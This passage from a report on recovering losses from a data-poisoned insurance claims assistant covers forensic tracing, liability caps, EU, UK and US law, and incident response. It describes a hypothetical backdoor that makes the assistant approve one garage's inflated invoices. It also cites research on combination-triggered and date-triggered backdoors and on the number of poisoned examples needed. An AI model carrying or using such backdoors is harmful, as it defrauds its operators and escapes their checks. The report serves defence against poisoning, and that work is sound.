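Whether the insurer can trace the 60 examples to the labelling firm depends on what the insurer did on the day of delivery. If both sides recorded the hash of the delivered file, the insurer can show that the examples were in it. If only the insurer recorded a hash, the firm can argue that somebody at the insurer changed the file before hashing it. If the insurer kept only the vendor's shuffled training file, the broker, the labelling firm and the vendor can each blame the other two. Records of which worker wrote each example,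 even if workers are identified only by code, can narrow the search further. If one worker wrote 58 of the 60, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

To prove causation, the insurer has the vendor retrain the model several times without the 60 poisoned examples, using different random seeds, and reruns the year's invoices through each version. If the original model recommended payment without inspection for 450 of the 500 invoices and the retrained models do so for 100 on average, the poison accounts for 350 payments. If the garage overcharged by €600 on each, the loss is €210,000. The firm will also argue that a human handler approved every payment and should have noticed, so the insurer needs logs of what the handler saw.

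This experiment can implicate the wrong supplier. Clarke and colleagues created a backdoor that appeared only when poisoned data was combined with closely matching clean data. If the same happened here, removing either the broker's clean half or the labellers' poisoned half would make the behaviour disappear. The experiment can therefore show which data the backdoor needed, but identifying who poisoned it requires the records.

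Under staged acceptance, the insurer takes delivery in batches and saves a model after training on each. This gives useful evidence but has a similar flaw. If a behaviour first appears after the third batch, that points to the third batch as the source. But in the simulated shop that Boisvert and colleagues built, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 100 nearly always worked. If two suppliers had each delivered 50, the model might have looked clean until the second delivery, and the second supplier would have taken all the blame.

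Acceptance can also weaken the insurer's position if the contract treats it as a waiver of later complaints, or if the supplier's promises expire after 12 months. Pallakonda and colleagues trained models whose backdoor stayed inactive until the system date reached a chosen year. The period for claiming over hidden alterations should therefore start when the insurer discovers them, subject to a longer overall limit.

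### The loss and the cap

The overpaid invoices are less than half of the insurer's loss in this example.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid invoices | 350 × €600 | €210,000 |
| Handling claims without the assistant for 20 days | 20,000 claims × 6 extra minutes × €40 an hour | €80,000 |
| Retraining and testing | Vendor's price | €90,000 |
| Outside investigator | Fixed fee | €60,000 |
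| Total | | €440,000 |

The labelling firm earns €120,000 a year from the insurer, and its contract caps liability at one year's fees. Even if the insurer proves its whole claim, it recovers only that amount, about 27% of its loss, before legal fees. Small changes in the contract's wording can greatly change how much the insurer recovers.

| Term | Insurer recovers | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|
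| No cap | €440,000 | €0 |
| Cap of one year's fees | €120,000 | €320,000 |
| Cap of three years' fees | €360,000 | €80,000 |
| Cap of three years' fees, with overpayments excluded as "consequential loss" | €230,000 | €210,000 |
| Cap of fees paid in the 12 months before the claim, when the last payment was 14 months earlier | €0 | €440,000 |

The last row describes a risk for one-off purchases, because the buyer may discover the poisoning long after the final invoice. Using a fixed sum or a multiple of the total price avoids this risk.

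Suppliers have a reason to insist on caps. If the firm makes a 10% profit on the contract, it earns €12,000 a year, and one uncapped claim like this would wipe out the profit from almost 37 such contracts. The firm might agree to a higher cap for altered data alone. Courts in many legal systems won't enforce a cap against a supplier's own fraud, but a labeller's dishonesty may not count as the firm's, so the contract should specify how the cap applies to it.

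An indemnity is a promise to reimburse a particular kind of loss. With one, the insurer may not have to prove that the supplier broke a separate promise. Many indemnities cover only claims by third parties, such as copyright owners. The money the insurer paid on the garage's inflated invoices is its own loss, so the indemnity has to cover such losses explicitly, and the contract has to state whether the liability cap applies to the indemnity.

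Insurance can pay a claim that a supplier couldn't pay from its own funds, provided the policy covers the event. A cyber policy may require unauthorised access, so it might not cover poisoning by a labeller who had permission to write labels. A professional liability policy may cover the firm's careless supervision but exclude deliberate acts, and some policies now exclude losses involving AI. The insurer that hired the supplier should read the policy wording instead of relying on a certificate that gives only the amount of cover. It should also check its own crime and cyber policies.

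### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning by name and requires high-risk AI systems to have technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). The article sets no test and no acceptable level of risk. The paragraph that mentions poisoning first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits an intruder better than a labeller the firm authorised to write labels. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

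Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Recital 88 in the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*) mentions suppliers of model training, retraining and testing, so the requirement plainly covers fine-tuning vendors. The article doesn't name datasets, though a broker's file is arguably a component. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

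Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation also added AI models to Article 25(4) and made breaches of that provision punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new fines cover "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes importers and distributors but not a company that only supplies a component, so it is unclear whether a regulator could fine a data broker.

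The insurer's assistant probably falls outside both articles anyway. For insurance, Annex III lists only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat claims management as not high-risk, even in health insurance. But the law firm William Fry explains that one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk, so if the company later used the assistant to price life policies too, all of it would come under the Act.

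That change could also make the insurer the system's legal provider, responsible for meeting Article 15. The original provider would then have to give the insurer documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore avoid this duty with one line in its standard terms, which can leave the insurer without the help it would need.

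An EU insurer may get more protection from the Digital Operational Resilience Act than from AI-specific law. The Act has applied to most insurers since January 2025 and lists terms that their contracts for digital services must contain, including help from the supplier after an incident and, for critical functions, rights of inspection and audit. It covers ongoing services, so a hosted model or a price feed is more likely to qualify than a dataset bought once.

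### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and its definition of a product includes software. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service on or after 9 December 2026.

The insurer can't use the directive to recover the €440,000 it paid out on inflated invoices, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally.

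If the insurer compensates a policyholder injured by a defective product, it may take over the policyholder's claim against the manufacturer. This helps the insurer in its ordinary business but does not help it recover losses caused by its own poisoned assistant.

The insurer could also be a defendant, because the directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Suppose the assistant approves a garage's brake repair without an inspection, the brakes fail and the driver is hurt. The driver would have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the injury, which might be difficult. If the driver succeeded, the insurer could not reduce what it owed by blaming the labeller, and no contract could limit the driver's claim. The insurer could then seek repayment from other liable companies, though the directive allows it to agree to waive that right against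 a small software supplier.

Injured people also get help proving their claims that businesses suing under a contract don't get. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The sample clause on missing records gives the insurer a similar but narrower presumption by contract.

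No other EU law fills the gap. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

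### Model clauses for public buyers

Private companies can borrow contract terms from the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, which include a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for all other AI, and a commentary. The light version is the closer fit for a claims assistant. It covers data governance, cybersecurity, logging and record-keeping, among other duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

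The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) binds only those who sign it, and carries a disclaimer that it is a working document, not an official position. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the clauses a source of best practice for private contracts. But they are written for a public body buying a finished system from one supplier. An insurer that buys data, labels and training separately would have to write its own terms on per-worker records and batch rejection. Article 25 also allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary terms for contracts with component suppliers, which would suit the insurer better.

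### The UK and the United States

The UK has no AI statute that imposes a duty to guard against data poisoning. According to Penningtons, existing regulators, including those for data protection and financial services, apply five general principles, one of which is "safety, security and robustness". The EU's AI Act can still apply to a UK company if clients in the EU use its system's output. Penningtons also mentions a cyber security bill, in committee when the firm wrote, that would set minimum standards for more companies, possibly including some AI suppliers.

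The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may matter more in a contract dispute. If a supplier uses its own standard terms, a court can strike down a liability cap it finds unreasonable, taking into account the supplier's resources and whether insurance was available. This may not help a commercial buyer with good lawyers. The Act's main controls also don't apply when English law governs only because the parties chose it, as may happen with an overseas labelling firm. UK product liability law, like the EU's, doesn't compensate a business for its own financial losses. The Procurement Act 2023 regulates how public bodies buy and gives a private insurer no rights.

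The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 15, so a buyer's protection comes mostly from contracts and state law. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, lets a buyer of goods revoke acceptance if a defect was hard to discover beforehand. The buyer loses any remedy unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the breach. The code also lets businesses exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Whether a dataset or a fine-tuned model counts as goods is uncertain, so a buyer should put these rights in the contract.

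Under a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which many states have adopted, US insurers should check third-party data and AI and, where appropriate, obtain audit rights. For federal agencies, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, restricts vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. That rule protects the agency's own data but does little to keep poisoned data out of its systems.

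### How much a contract can do

Many of the people who might poison the insurer's system will never sign a contract with it. The insurer can't sue an anonymous commenter, or a plug-in author who used a false name. Even if it wins a case against a small labelling firm, the firm may be unable to pay. Large suppliers can pay but often won't negotiate. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, the US bank, makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A small insurer is unlikely to get better terms from a leading AI developer.

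These objections are largely right about compensation but weaker against terms that work without a lawsuit. Overpayments in the example average €840 a working day, so a warning that arrives 15 working days earlier saves €12,600, and nobody has to prove who was responsible. Per-worker records help the insurer find the other bad examples even if the firm is bankrupt. The insurer can also withhold 20% of the €120,000 price, or €24,000, until six months after the assistant goes live, which gives the supplier a reason to answer questions.

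The deterrent effect of such terms is less certain. A saboteur who expects the labelling firm to trace each label may choose another target or use several accounts. A firm that could lose a payment has some reason to check its workers, but a low liability cap can make it cheaper to pay for an occasional failure than to prevent it. For most buyers, clauses on records and early notice are therefore worth more bargaining effort than a higher cap that the supplier couldn't pay.

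### What to do when poisoning is suspected

Suppose a claims handler notices that the insurer's assistant never questions invoices from one garage. The insurer doesn't yet know whether the cause is poisoning, an honest pattern in the data or a software fault. The insurer should limit the damage while preserving the evidence for all three explanations.

The insurer stops the assistant from recommending payments and sends the affected claims to human handlers. It disconnects any suspect plug-in or feed and halts training, updates and automatic deletion. Staff shouldn't wipe or reinstall a computer that may hold traces of an intruder.

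Somebody copies the delivered files, training mixture, weights, prompts, settings and logs, then records their hashes and who made the copies. For a hosted model, the insurer asks the vendor in writing to keep the exact version that was running. Both steps have to happen before any repair, because retraining over the only copy of the model would destroy the evidence of what it did.

The contract may set a deadline for telling the supplier about suspected poisoning, and the insurer's own policies probably require prompt notice to their underwriters. If personal data may have leaked, EU and UK data protection law generally requires the company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The first message to a supplier should describe the behaviour without accusing anyone and ask the supplier to preserve records.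 It should go to a named security contact, because a wider announcement could reach the labeller responsible.

The insurer rolls back to the last version of the model from before the suspect data was added. It first tests that version with the garage's invoices, because poison may have arrived in an earlier batch too. If no earlier version passes, handlers do the work themselves. If a document or plug-in is poisoned, the insurer instead removes it from the live system and deletes any saved copies.

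The vendor retrains from a trusted base model and leaves out the whole suspect batch, not just the examples already found. Because the insurer knows at least one likely trigger, it can run paired tests with that garage's name and with others like it. It should also exclude the old assistant's assessments from the new training data. While the new model is in testing, handlers can reopen past claims, including any that the assistant wrongly refused.
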